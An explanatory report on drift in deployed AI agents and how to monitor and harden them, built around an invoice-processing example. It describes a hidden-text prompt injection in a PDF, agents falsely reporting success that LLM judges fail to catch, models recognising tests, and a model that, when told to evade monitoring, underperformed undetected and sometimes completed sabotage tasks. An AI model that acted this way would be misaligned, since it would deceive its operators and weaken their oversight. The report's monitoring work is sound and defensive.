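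The errors are hard to notice. As similar entries piled up in Naive RAG's store, the assistant rarely said that it didn't know and increasingly gave another person's value. The instructions asked for only a name or a number, which discouraged "I don't know", so Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive. They also tested requests that need a remembered fact but don't ask for it directly, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist". Accuracy was lower than for direct questions. Most of the failed replies still looked finished, and only a minority asked the user for the missing fact.

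Instructions can also decay as people edit them. In February the finance team tells the invoice agent to hold disputed invoices until the buyer confirms them. In May, after a complaint, the team adds that invoices from key suppliers must never wait. In June a key supplier sends a disputed invoice, so the two rules conflict, and the agent follows one of them. AgingBench doesn't test this kind of decay.

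### Finding the step that failed

To answer from memory, an agent has to write the fact down, find it again, and use it correctly. A wrong answer looks the same whichever step failed, so Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions to identify the failed step.

In the first condition, the agent works as usual. In the second, the researchers replace its search with a perfect one that always returns the stored notes with the right answer and the ones with tempting wrong answers, whatever the agent searches for. In the third, they also bypass the stored notes and give the model the relevant passages from the original conversations. These again include the wrong answers, so the model still has to pick out the right one.

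Call the shares of correct answers A1, A2 and A3. The gaps between them estimate the three errors:

- read error = A2 − A1 (the fact was in the store, but the search didn't deliver it)
- write error = A3 − A2 (the fact was in the original conversation, but the store didn't hold it in usable form)
- use error = 1 − A3 (the model had the evidence and still got the answer wrong)

Suppose the manufacturer tests its invoice agent on 100 questions about suppliers' arrangements, using questions it already knows the answers to. The agent gets 60 right as deployed, 85 with perfect search, and 95 with the original emails. The read error is 25 questions, the write error 10 and the use error 5, which add up to the 40 wrong answers. A better search could recover up to 25 of them. The most obvious upgrade, a better model for answering, would help least, probably recovering about five if the search and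 notes stayed the same.

One question from AgingBench shows why the distinction matters. A user's budget app worked with one bank, and an app belonging to an acquaintance, Alex, worked with another. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems named the bank that Alex's app used. Perfect search corrected the answer for three of the six, but the other three needed the original conversation. One of those three, Mem0, had stored the sentence about the bank with "it" as the subject, so nothing in its store linked that bank to Alex's app.

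Systems that read their whole memory at once have no search to replace, so the researchers check whether the memory text contained the right answer. They count a missing answer as a write error and an answer the model overlooked as a read error.

The method probably understates use errors, because the second and third conditions give the model only relevant material. With clean evidence, a model working with Mem0 got 2% of the answers wrong at session 50. When the researchers mixed the same evidence into the material the model would normally see, it got 20% wrong. If the manufacturer fixes its search, it might therefore recover fewer than 25 answers. Zhu and colleagues use the gaps to identify the step likely to be at fault, and don't claim to divide the causes exactly.

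Operators can copy the method only if they can read the agent's memory and have kept the original records. If the manufacturer deletes supplier emails after 90 days, it can't run the third condition for anything older.

These results may not fully apply to agents in service, because the histories are artificial, some of the filler conversation recurs from one history to the next, and most of the models are small. When given the whole history to read, a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, answered 99% of the questions correctly. Even the small Haiku 5.5, also given the whole history, got 97% of the basic facts right at session 50, with no decline since session 8. An agent with a short history may therefore not need a memory system. The 50 sessions come to about 122,000 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the invoice agent would read about 10 million tokens a month if each invoice took 1,000.

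An agent that reads the full history can still lose track of how many times a fact has changed. Given the full history, GPT-6 Luna correctly counted the versions of a fact in 92% of cases when there were six versions, but in only 6% when there were 30. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such information in a structured form that the agent updates as it goes. The manufacturer could do this by putting payment terms in the accounting system's supplier records, where a new value replaces the old one and ordinary code can count the changes.

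The direct questions in the main experiments bias the results the other way, toward fewer errors, because agents did worse when they had to use a fact in a task than when they were asked for it directly. Nobody has yet used AgingBench's method to follow agents in real service for months, so the table is more reliable for ranking risks than for predicting error rates.

### Tools that change

The invoice agent's search tool gets the total of a purchase order from the accounting software. Suppose the total has always included tax, but an update from the software's supplier changes the field to exclude it. The agent then compares an invoice for €1,190 with an order for €1,000, finds that they don't match, and passes the invoice to a clerk. No error message appears, because the tool still returns a valid number.

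An agent's skills can also go out of date. Skills are written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them, for instance to set up a server or write software tests. They can mention web addresses, version numbers and settings that later change. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 49 real skills and found that 22 contained at least one outdated detail.

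Many such changes are harmless. When version 3 of a program comes out, a skill that mentions version 2.1 only in a comment still works, but one whose installation command specifies version 2.1 may fail. Fan and colleagues built a monitor, SkillGuard, that uses a language model to identify the values a skill depends on, then checks only those against public sources such as software registries. In 599 test cases where nothing important had changed, SkillGuard raised no false alarms, while a simpler monitor that checked every value had a false alarm rate of 40%.

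On the 49 real skills, SkillGuard found 12 of the 22 outdated ones. It also flagged two that the researchers had labelled as current but that turned out, on a second look, to be outdated. It works best for web addresses and version numbers and less well for changes in data formats or login methods. It would probably miss the tax problem, because the purchase order field keeps its name and no public registry records what the number means.

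The study covers skills for programming work at one point in time. It doesn't show how long the skills took to go out of date, or how many of the outdated ones would have made an agent fail. Some agents can read an error message and look up the new address.

Fan and colleagues also tested how much a diagnosis helps a model repair a stale skill. The model succeeded in 10% of cases when told only that the skill was stale, 60% when given a plain description of what had changed, and 78% when given the exact assumption that had failed. The difference between the last two rates isn't statistically significant, but both are far higher than the first. No repair worked in the three cases where a login method had changed.

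### Updates to the model

The developer of a rented model can release a new version and withdraw the old one, which forces the operator to swap. Suppose the invoice agent's instructions tell it to send "anything unusual" to a clerk. The old version passed on 500 invoices a month. The new one takes "unusual" to include any invoice with a handwritten date, and passes on 900. The instructions are the same, but the finance team had unknowingly fitted them to the old version. (Retraining a model can upset a working harness for the same reason.)

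Developers may also alter a model without changing its version name. *The Model Upgrade Trap* (2026), an article on the software blog tianpan.co, claims that they do and cites a study that found ChatGPT behaved differently months apart under the same version name. This evidence is second-hand and can't show how often this happens today.

Gartner's *AI Model Updates* recommends watching for such changes by comparing financial outputs for identical customer profiles each week. This is a sensible check, but identical inputs can produce different outputs even when nobody has changed the model. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on financial tasks. Two small models gave the same output every time at the setting meant to remove randomness. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent in only 12.5% of cases whatever the setting, although the margin of error runs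 from 3.5% to 36%.

Khatchadourian and Franco call this "output drift", but it can occur without any change over time. If the invoice agent books the same test invoice to different accounts in two successive weeks, it might have done the same within a single afternoon. The manufacturer needs to know how much the answers normally vary before it blames the developer.

### Different work

An agent can get worse because its work changes. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 article on AI in radiology, distinguishes three kinds of change in a model's data, and each has a counterpart at the manufacturer.

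The first, covariate shift, is a change in the inputs. The manufacturer buys a company in Portugal, and a fifth of its invoices now arrive in Portuguese. The second, prior probability shift, is a change in the mix of correct answers. If disputed invoices rise from 1% to 5% of the total, an agent that misses half of them will miss 250 a month instead of 50, even though its skill hasn't changed. The third, concept drift, is a change in the correct answer for the same input. The finance department starts counting laptops under €1,000 as office costs instead of equipment, but the agent keeps booking them as equipment because nobody has updated its instructions.

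These cases need different fixes. The new accounting rule requires adding one line to the instructions. Invoices in Portuguese might require another model or some worked examples. Extra checks could be enough for the disputed invoices.

### New attacks and accumulated permissions

AgingBench and SkillGuard measure whether an agent still works. An agent can stay accurate but become more dangerous, either because attackers have learned more about it or because it can do more damage when it goes wrong.

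Suppose a fraudster hides white text in a PDF invoice, instructing the agent to treat the invoice as approved. In January the agent ignores the text and sends the invoice to a clerk. The fraudster tries other wordings, and in August one of them works. The agent hasn't changed, and it handles ordinary invoices as well as before. The manufacturer's January security test was accurate at the time, but it covered only attacks that were already known.

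An agent's permissions tend to accumulate because employees request new ones when they need them but seldom have a reason to give them back. The invoice agent starts with access to the mailbox, the purchase orders and the payment schedule. In March the finance team wants it to correct suppliers' postal addresses, which the accounting system allows only if the agent can also edit bank details. In June the agent gets access to a subsidiary's accounts for a two-week clean-up, and nobody removes that access afterwards.

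Each request was reasonable by itself, but together they produced an agent that reads emails from strangers, can change where money goes, and can send it from two companies' accounts. In January, the fraudster's hidden text could have got one false invoice approved, but by August it could redirect every payment meant for a genuine supplier.

### Cheaper and better alternatives

An unchanged agent can also fall behind newer models. If a new model does the invoice agent's job equally well for 4 cents an invoice instead of 10, the manufacturer is spending €600 a month more than it has to. If testing the new model costs €3,000 in staff time, the switch pays for itself in five months.

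The same applies to quality. A hundred wrong bookings a month may have been an excellent result when the manufacturer launched the agent but a mediocre one two years later, as the alternatives improve. The agent has no fault to find, so monitoring it won't reveal the problem unless it is also compared with those alternatives.

### How common is drift?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that teams of agents that pass work to one another complete 87.3% of their tasks while stable and 50.6% after they have drifted. Neither figure comes from observing deployed agents, so they don't show that severe drift is normal. The paper proposes an index that combines 12 measures of stability, such as whether the agents use the same tools as before and how often people have to step in.

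All of Rath's results come from simulation, so the rate of drift depends on the simulation's assumptions. The paper describes 847 simulated workflows, modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems over the equivalent of three to 18 months. Its limitations section misleadingly refers to data from financial services and to "observation windows" of up to 18 months, as if somebody had watched real agents.

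The comparison is also partly circular. Rath uses the index, which includes how often people intervene, to sort the workflows into drifted and stable, and then reports that the drifted ones need about three times as many interventions. The paper may be useful as a list of things to measure, but it provides no evidence of how often deployed agents get worse.

The other figure is that 91% of language models in production drift within 90 days. tianpan.co's *The Six-Month Cliff* attributes it to "industry data" and names no source in the text, but one of the 12 links at the end leads to a page by InsightFinder, a software vendor. An article on DEV Community credits the figure to InsightFinder and warns that nobody has independently verified the method.

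The 91% figure probably comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which found that quality declined over time in 91% of 128 cases. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) restated the result in a catchier form. No document connects the study to the claim about language models, so this attribution is based on the matching percentage and similar wording.

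If that is the origin, the claim has changed almost completely. Vela and colleagues tested four conventional kinds of model, which predict a number from a table of data, on 32 datasets about hospital delays, flight delays, weather and share prices, making 128 cases. None involved a language model, and none was in production. For each case, they simulated 20,000 deployments on historical data, each time training a model on one year's records, testing it on records from a later date, and comparing its error with the error at the time of training. The 91% is the share of cases in which the models got worse at some point as they aged, with no 90-day limit.

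The study does give operators reason not to rely on changes in the data alone to predict which model will fail. On one of the datasets, a neural network was accurate for a year and then abruptly got worse, while a simpler model remained accurate throughout. But the manufacturer can't use the 91% figure to estimate how likely its invoice agent is to get worse by spring.

### From cause to repair

The table lists each cause with the part of the agent that needs attention first. Several causes can occur together. For example, a new model may misinterpret the old instructions and also drop notes from memory.

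| Cause | What happens to the invoice agent | Part that needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A weekly rewrite drops a supplier's freight rule | The way the agent shortens its notes; the lost note, from an old copy |
| Interference | A search returns other suppliers' rules | The memory search |
| Revision | Old payment terms remain beside the new ones | The handling of outdated notes, or a supplier record in place of notes |
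| Maintenance | A new model drops notes when it takes over the memory | The memory, from a copy made before the switch |
| Use error | The agent finds the right note and misapplies it | The instructions or the model |
| Conflicting instructions | Two rules apply to the same invoice | The instructions |
| Changed tool or interface | Order totals no longer include tax | The tool's code or its description |
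| Model update | The agent sends many more invoices to clerks | The instructions, or the choice of model version |
| Different work | Laptops now belong in another account | The instructions or worked examples; sometimes the model |
| New attack | Hidden text in a PDF gets an invoice approved | Guardrails and permissions |
| Accumulated permissions | The agent can edit suppliers' bank details | Permissions |
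| Better alternative | Another model does the same work for less | None; the operator has to compare costs and results |

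## What monitoring data would show that an agent needs a change?

Different faults can produce the same symptom, so an operator needs some data to notice a problem and other data to find its cause. The table lists eight kinds of data and the decision each one informs.

| Data | What the manufacturer would record | Decision it informs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces (the record of each run) | The invoice, the model's outputs, every tool call and its result | Which part to repair | A trace shows what the agent did, but not whether it was right |
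| Checked outcomes | A clerk's verdict on a random sample of invoices | Whether to repair, roll back, swap the model or suspend | Small samples miss moderate declines |
| Human corrections and escalations | Bookings that clerks change and invoices that the agent passes to them, with reasons | Whether to change the instructions | Clerks who trust the agent may stop looking |
| Incidents and near misses | Payments to the wrong party, and forbidden actions that a guardrail blocked | Whether to suspend or harden | A low count can come from luck or poor detection |
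| Permissions held against permissions used | What the agent's account may do, and what it has done in the last 90 days | Which permissions to remove | The agent may need some permissions only once a year |
| Cost per completed task | Fees, upkeep and clerks' repair time, divided by the number of invoices | Whether to look for a cheaper model or retire the agent | Errors that nobody finds don't appear in it |
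| Repeated fixed tests | Results on the same 200 old invoices, weekly and after each change | Whether to release an update or roll it back | Old invoices may not resemble current ones |
| Dependent systems | Everything that reads the agent's output, such as the month-end accounts | How to suspend or retire the agent safely | Somebody's private spreadsheet may not be on the list |

Traces are most useful for finding the cause of a problem. If the accounting software stops including tax in order totals, the trace of any affected invoice will show the search tool returning €1,000 for an order that comes to €1,190 with tax. The manufacturer should also record which versions of the model, instructions and tools were running. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends tagging every change to these, so that a team can compare the date of a decline with the dates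 of the changes. If the manufacturer made no changes before a decline, the cause may be a change in its suppliers, its software or the rented model.

Traces also allow checks that need no judgement. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) requires every figure an agent states to match a result it received from a tool. If the invoice agent schedules a payment of €1,910 when the only total in its trace is €1,190, a few lines of code can catch the error.

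The IT department can check permissions by comparing what the agent's account is allowed to do with what it has done, and asking the finance team about every difference. This doesn't need a sample or a statistical test. The comparison would show that the agent hasn't opened the subsidiary's accounts since the clean-up in June, and that it has corrected postal addresses but never bank details.

The cost per task should include the work of repairing failures, which the manufacturer's figure of 40 cents per invoice leaves out. If the agent mishandles 800 of its 10,000 invoices and each repair costs €5 in clerk's time, the full cost is 80 cents per invoice. If mishandled invoices rise to 1,200, the cost rises to €1 per invoice, although the model fees stay the same.

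### Corrections depend on the people who make them

Staff corrections take no extra work to collect, but they also reflect how closely staff supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined supervision in records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

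Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving steps in advance to stepping in when something needs redirecting. An operator that saw only the interruptions might wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse. If the manufacturer's clerks correct fewer bookings this month, the agent may have improved, or the clerks may just be checking less carefully.

Anthropic also had its Claude model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in others, the user had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). The manufacturer's clerks should therefore choose a reason from a short list whenever they correct a booking. Otherwise the count of corrections will include the finance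 department's changes of mind as well as the agent's mistakes.

A rise in escalations also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent needs a change. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The invoice agent may pass more invoices to clerks because the invoices have become harder.

### What practitioners say is missing

For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. They reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees from a NIST consortium.

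The researchers sorted what they collected into six categories of monitoring: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether its infrastructure provides consistent service), human factors (how people and the system interact), security, compliance, and large-scale impacts on people. At the manufacturer, wrong bookings fall under functionality and hidden text in a PDF under security.

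The most serious gap in monitoring the invoice agent is ground truth, a reliable record of the right answers. Rao and colleagues cite research that found such records are often late, expensive or unavailable for deployed systems. The manufacturer has no list of the correct account for each new invoice, and if it had one, it wouldn't need the agent to choose the account.

Scattered logs are another barrier. The email provider, the model's developer and the accounting software's supplier each hold part of the record for a single invoice. The manufacturer may be unable to reconstruct what happened unless it attaches the same run number to every part of the record.

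The model's developer usually can't do this monitoring for the company running the agent. For the same study of autonomy, Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by customers' agents running on its models, but it could not reliably link separate requests into one agent's session. Claude estimated that 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 0.8% were irreversible. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data. They also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated.

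Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, and only a few percent were in finance. A later study by Anthropic, of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, covered only Claude Code. Neither study gives a normal error rate that the manufacturer could compare with its invoice agent's.

Workshop attendees also wanted baselines, and thresholds for when a deviation should start a review. One said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. Rao and colleagues collected opinions but didn't measure how common each problem is. Their evidence stops in June 2025, so it can't show whether newer monitoring tools have solved any of these problems.

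### Checking what the agent did

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking what it did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task when the system it was working on shows that it hasn't. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, in which models from eight families handled airline, retail and telecom requests.

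The models failed in 1,730 runs. In the airline and retail tasks, they falsely claimed success in nearly half of the failed runs, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they did so in only 3%. A customer who can check may discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks had one, so the difference could have another cause.

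Many companies have a second model read each trace and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested how well five such judges could tell false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when Advani gave three of them the full task requirements. The judges tended to accept an agent's claim of success when its closing message was confident.

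A simple word-frequency classifier did better. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But half of the runs the classifier flagged had succeeded, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were all models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may be harder to mislead.

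Advani recommends checking the system itself when the stakes are high. When the invoice agent reports that it has scheduled a payment of €1,190 for 30 June, ordinary code can search the accounting system for a payment to that supplier with that amount and date. This catches reported payments that don't exist. A clerk still has to compare the invoice with the booking to catch an invoice booked to the wrong account.

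### How many invoices to check

Suppose a clerk counts an invoice as a success if the agent matched it to the right order, booked it to the right account, and correctly chose whether to pay it or pass it on. The manufacturer knows from several thousand earlier checks that the agent succeeds 92% of the time. It wants to notice a fall to 88%, which would mean 400 more mishandled invoices a month.

Write p₀ for the old success rate and p₁ for the new one. The number of invoices the clerk has to check is approximately:

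n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test that looks only for a decline. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it has happened. The square roots measure how much results vary from one invoice to the next. With success rates of 0.92 and 0.88, the formula gives 324 invoices. The clerk would expect about 26 failures among them at the old rate and 39 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at about 34.

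If each check takes five minutes, 324 checks take 27 hours. Detecting a smaller change takes many more checks because the formula squares the difference between the rates. It takes about 1,221 checks to detect a fall to 90%, but 60 to detect a fall to 82%. Without a long earlier record, the manufacturer would have to estimate the old rate from a sample, and would need about 695 checks from before the change and 695 from after it.

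The same sample can support the rule to act when more than 200 of a month's 10,000 invoices seem to be in the wrong account. In a sample of 324, the clerk would act on seven or more wrong bookings. If the true number is still 100 a month, the rule would give a false alarm in about 5% of months. If it has risen to 300, the clerk would notice in about 85% of months. With only 100 checks, the rule would give a false alarm in 8% of months and miss the rise in about 40%.

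These figures hold only for a random sample. A clerk who picks invoices that look odd will find more errors to correct, but the manufacturer can't compare the resulting error rate with its baseline.

### What a clean record proves

Serious incidents are too rare for this method. Suppose the agent has processed 30,000 invoices in three months without paying a fraudster. If the chance of such a payment is p for each invoice, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^30,000, which is 5% when p is about 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of runs without an incident gives approximately the same limit.

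At 10,000 invoices a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 is one fraudulent payment a month, and the clean record doesn't rule that out. The calculation assumes that the manufacturer would have noticed every fraudulent payment. If it relies on a clerk who checks 324 invoices a month, it has evidence from only 972 runs over the three months. The upper limit is then about 1 in 324, or about 31 fraudulent payments a month.

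Ruling out a rate of severe harm above one in a million would take three million invoices, or 25 years of work. Even that record wouldn't show whether the agent would resist hidden text that a fraudster worded in a new way. For rare and severe harm, the operator can learn more from the agent's permissions and from near misses, such as attempts to edit bank details that a guardrail blocked. A rise in near misses might mean more attacks, a worse agent or a more sensitive guardrail, so someone has to read the traces before choosing a remedy.

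### Correcting an automatic grader

A model could grade all 10,000 invoices, but its mistakes make a decline look smaller. Suppose the manufacturer's grader passes 95% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. If s is the true success rate, then:

pass rate = 0.95 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s)

When the agent's success rate is 92%, the grader passes 89.8% of runs. When it is 88%, the grader passes 87.2%. A four-point drop in the success rate therefore appears as a 2.6-point drop in the pass rate, and detecting it takes about 898 graded runs instead of 324.

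The manufacturer can solve the equation for s to get the true rate, which is (pass rate − 0.30) ÷ 0.65. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and gives a way to calculate its margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and which epidemiologists have long used.

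The 95% and 30% have to be measured on runs that a person has also graded. A random sample of 324 runs contains only about 26 bad ones, so if the grader passes 30% of those, its true pass rate for bad runs could easily be anywhere from 12% to 48%. The clerk should therefore collect extra bad runs for testing the grader.

The correction can fail badly after a model swap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for two models, because the grader may judge their work differently. Suppose a new model explains its bad decisions more persuasively, and the grader passes 50% of them instead of 30%. If the success rate falls to 88%, the grader passes 89.6% of runs, almost the same as before. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives a success rate of 91.7%, so the manufacturer misses nearly the whole decline. The manufacturer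 should have a clerk grade a new sample after every model swap.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one rises with the number of tests. If the manufacturer tests once a month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the agent never changes. With weekly tests, the chance is 93%. If the manufacturer tests after every checked invoice and stops at the first significant result, a false alarm is almost certain in the long run.

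Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends methods that statisticians developed for continuous inspection. These methods set a threshold for the whole stream of results and balance the rate of false alarms against the delay before a real change triggers an alarm. One of the oldest is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from a 1954 paper by Page.

A CUSUM score for the invoice agent could start at zero, rise by nine points for each failed check, and fall by one for each success, but never below zero. The manufacturer would start a review when the score reached 75.

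The points reflect how strongly each result suggests the worse success rate. A failure is 1.5 times as likely at an 88% success rate as at 92%, while a success is only about 4% less likely. Ignoring sign, the logarithm of the first ratio is about nine times that of the second. The score tends to fall by 0.2 points per check and stay near zero at the old rate of 92%, but tends to rise by 0.2 points per check at the new rate of 88%.

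If the clerk spreads 324 checks evenly over each month, this rule gives a false alarm about once a year. It detects a fall to 88% after about 277 checks on average, or a little less than a month. Its main advantage over a monthly test is that it detects bigger problems sooner. It would detect a collapse to 70% after about 38 checks, or three or four days. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection, and the right balance depends partly on the consequences of acting on a false alarm.

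These numbers are valid only if the results are independent, and Xie warns that this is often untrue for deployed language models. If a supplier with a new layout sends 60 invoices in one morning, nine failed checks in a row would set off the alarm, even though only one supplier is affected. The manufacturer could avoid this by checking at most one invoice per supplier each day.

Besides the success rate, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends tracking behaviour, such as how many steps the agent takes, which tools it chooses and how often it passes work to people. A team collects a baseline over two to four weeks, then updates it weekly or monthly so that legitimate changes don't keep triggering alarms.

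A moving baseline can hide a slow decline. If the invoice agent loses half a point of accuracy a month, each month looks much like the one before, yet the agent is four points worse after eight months. The manufacturer can let the baseline move for measures like the number of steps per invoice, but it should keep comparing the success rate with the original 92%.

Changes in behaviour are also weak evidence of failure. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested a monitor on programs for tasks such as playing video games and adjusting the capacity of an online service. When conditions changed, the monitor's general statistics triggered an alarm in 94% of cases where the program was failing and 71% of cases where it still worked. A simple count of successes triggered an alarm in 65% of failing cases and 10% of working ones.

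The exact rates may not carry over to an invoice agent, but they support AWS's advice to send unusual behaviour to a person for review and to escalate only security problems immediately. If the invoice agent suddenly takes twice as many steps, the sensible response is to check more outcomes before changing its model.

### Tests that a model recognises

Fixed tests avoid the problem of missing ground truth because the manufacturer already knows the answers. The test set could contain 200 old invoices, plus questions about suppliers' arrangements like those Zhu and colleagues used to find faults in an agent's memory. But the results may not predict performance on live work if the model detects a test and behaves differently.

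Some current models recognise when they are being tested. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. The figure doesn't show how often Astra behaved differently as a result, and the rate could be quite different for routine office work. OpenAI cautions in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

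The manufacturer can make its tests harder to recognise by sending the old invoices through the normal mailbox with current dates, while connecting the agent to a copy of the accounting system. It should also compare the test results with the clerk's checks of live invoices. If the agent handles 98% of test invoices correctly but only 88% of live ones, the test is no longer useful, most likely because suppliers' invoices have changed since the manufacturer collected the test set. The model might also be recognising the test.

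### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this chain of thought for signs that the model intends to break a rule. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that this works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack.

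In tests where OpenAI mostly told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. According to Forkast, monitors that looked only at actions worked better on Astra than on Sol.

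If an agent's reasoning mentions a forbidden action, an operator should still investigate. But innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, at least for this model. The accounting system's log of changes to bank details is more dependable because the model doesn't write it.

### What to keep, and for how long

Keeping every trace forever would make faults easier to investigate, but traces contain private information. An invoice from a self-employed electrician may include a home address and a personal bank account. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to balance privacy against detailed monitoring, and that removing names may not be enough, because times and other details can still identify a person. If another company runs the grader or the monitoring tool, that company also receives this information.

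Storage costs very little for an agent of this size. If each trace takes up one megabyte with its PDF, a month of invoices needs ten gigabytes. The larger expense is the clerk's 27 hours of checking, which would cost €1,080 a month at €40 an hour, more than the €1,000 the manufacturer pays in model fees. For agents with much longer runs, storing and grading the traces could also become expensive.

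The manufacturer could keep a short record of every run for several years, with the run number, the versions in use, the tools called, the cost and any correction, but not the contents of the invoice. It could delete most full traces after 90 days, keep only those from incidents and from a small random sample, and let only the people who investigate faults see them. Without the deleted traces, it could not establish some causes. If an annual audit finds a series of wrong bookings from ten months earlier, the short records may show that they began in the week of a model swap, but the manufacturer will need a surviving trace to find out what the new model did wrong.

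## When is it enough to harden an agent?

Hardening leaves the model unchanged. It is usually the fastest remedy and the easiest to undo, so it makes sense to consider it first. It is enough when something outside the model can detect the failure and stop it before it does harm. For example, ordinary code can compare the account number on a payment with the one in the supplier's record and block the payment if they differ. Hardening works much less well for failures of judgement spread over many ordinary actions, such as 300 wrong bookings among 10,000, because none of them looks unusual by itself.

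### How guardrails work and what they cost

Narrower permissions are the most dependable guardrail because they don't require anyone to notice an attack, but they also reduce the work the agent can do. If the IT department withdraws the invoice agent's right to edit bank details, the agent also loses access to postal addresses, and a clerk has to correct those. At five minutes each, 40 corrections a month would take the clerk a little over three hours.

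Separating test and live systems lets an agent make mistakes on a copy. The manufacturer could connect each new version of its agent to a copy of the accounting system until it passes its tests. Somebody then has to maintain the copy so that it stays similar to the original. An agent that pays suppliers must eventually use the live system, so separation protects that system mainly during testing. Separation is more useful for coding agents, whose work can stay in the copy until a person releases it.

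With human approval, the agent prepares an action and software holds it until a person approves it. A clerk can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a cleaning company billing for steel. But approval is expensive. If the agent schedules 9,500 payments a month and each approval takes one minute, clerks spend 158 hours a month on approvals. At €40 an hour, this costs about €6,300, more than the €4,000 the manufacturer spends on running the agent.

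An input filter examines material before the model acts on it, and an output filter examines the action the model has chosen. Anthropic uses both in some of its products. "Probes" look for injected instructions in tool results, and a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past both to succeed. Filters cost money, add delay, and sometimes block valid work.

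Spending limits restrict the damage but don't show what caused it. Suppose the agent can pay no more than €20,000 a day in total to suppliers it has never paid before, and somebody checks the payments the next morning. A fraud that uses new suppliers can't cost more than €20,000 before that check. The same limit may delay genuine payments at the end of the month, and a patient fraudster can stay below it. Limits on the number of steps or the model fees per invoice stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

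An action-sequence monitor examines a whole run instead of one action at a time. The invoice agent might have good reasons to correct an address, change a bank account and schedule a payment. If it does all three within minutes of an email from an unknown sender, the monitor should hold the payment. Code can recognise a short pattern like this, but longer runs may need a second model to read the trace. That model costs money to run and makes mistakes, like the judges that accepted confident false claims in Advani's tests.

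Instructions take almost no effort to add but, unlike permissions, can't enforce anything. Their wording can still matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to tell a model that it should not use the internet, rather than saying it has no access. If the model turns out to have access after all, it may become less likely to treat the systems it finds as real.

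### Four levels of autonomy

The research firm Gartner (2026) divides agents into four levels by what they can do without a person. The table applies the levels to the invoice agent.

| Level | What the invoice agent does | Main controls that Gartner recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads invoices and orders, and answers a clerk's questions | Limited data access, user logins, usage logs, basic tests |
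| Advise | Proposes a booking and a payment, which a clerk enters | The same, plus accuracy tests and training on when to rely on the agent |
| Act with approval | Schedules each payment after a clerk approves it | Security tests, approval records, a plan for incidents |
| Act autonomously | Schedules payments alone, while clerks review exceptions and logs | Continuous monitoring, enforced guardrails, fast rollback, automatic stops |

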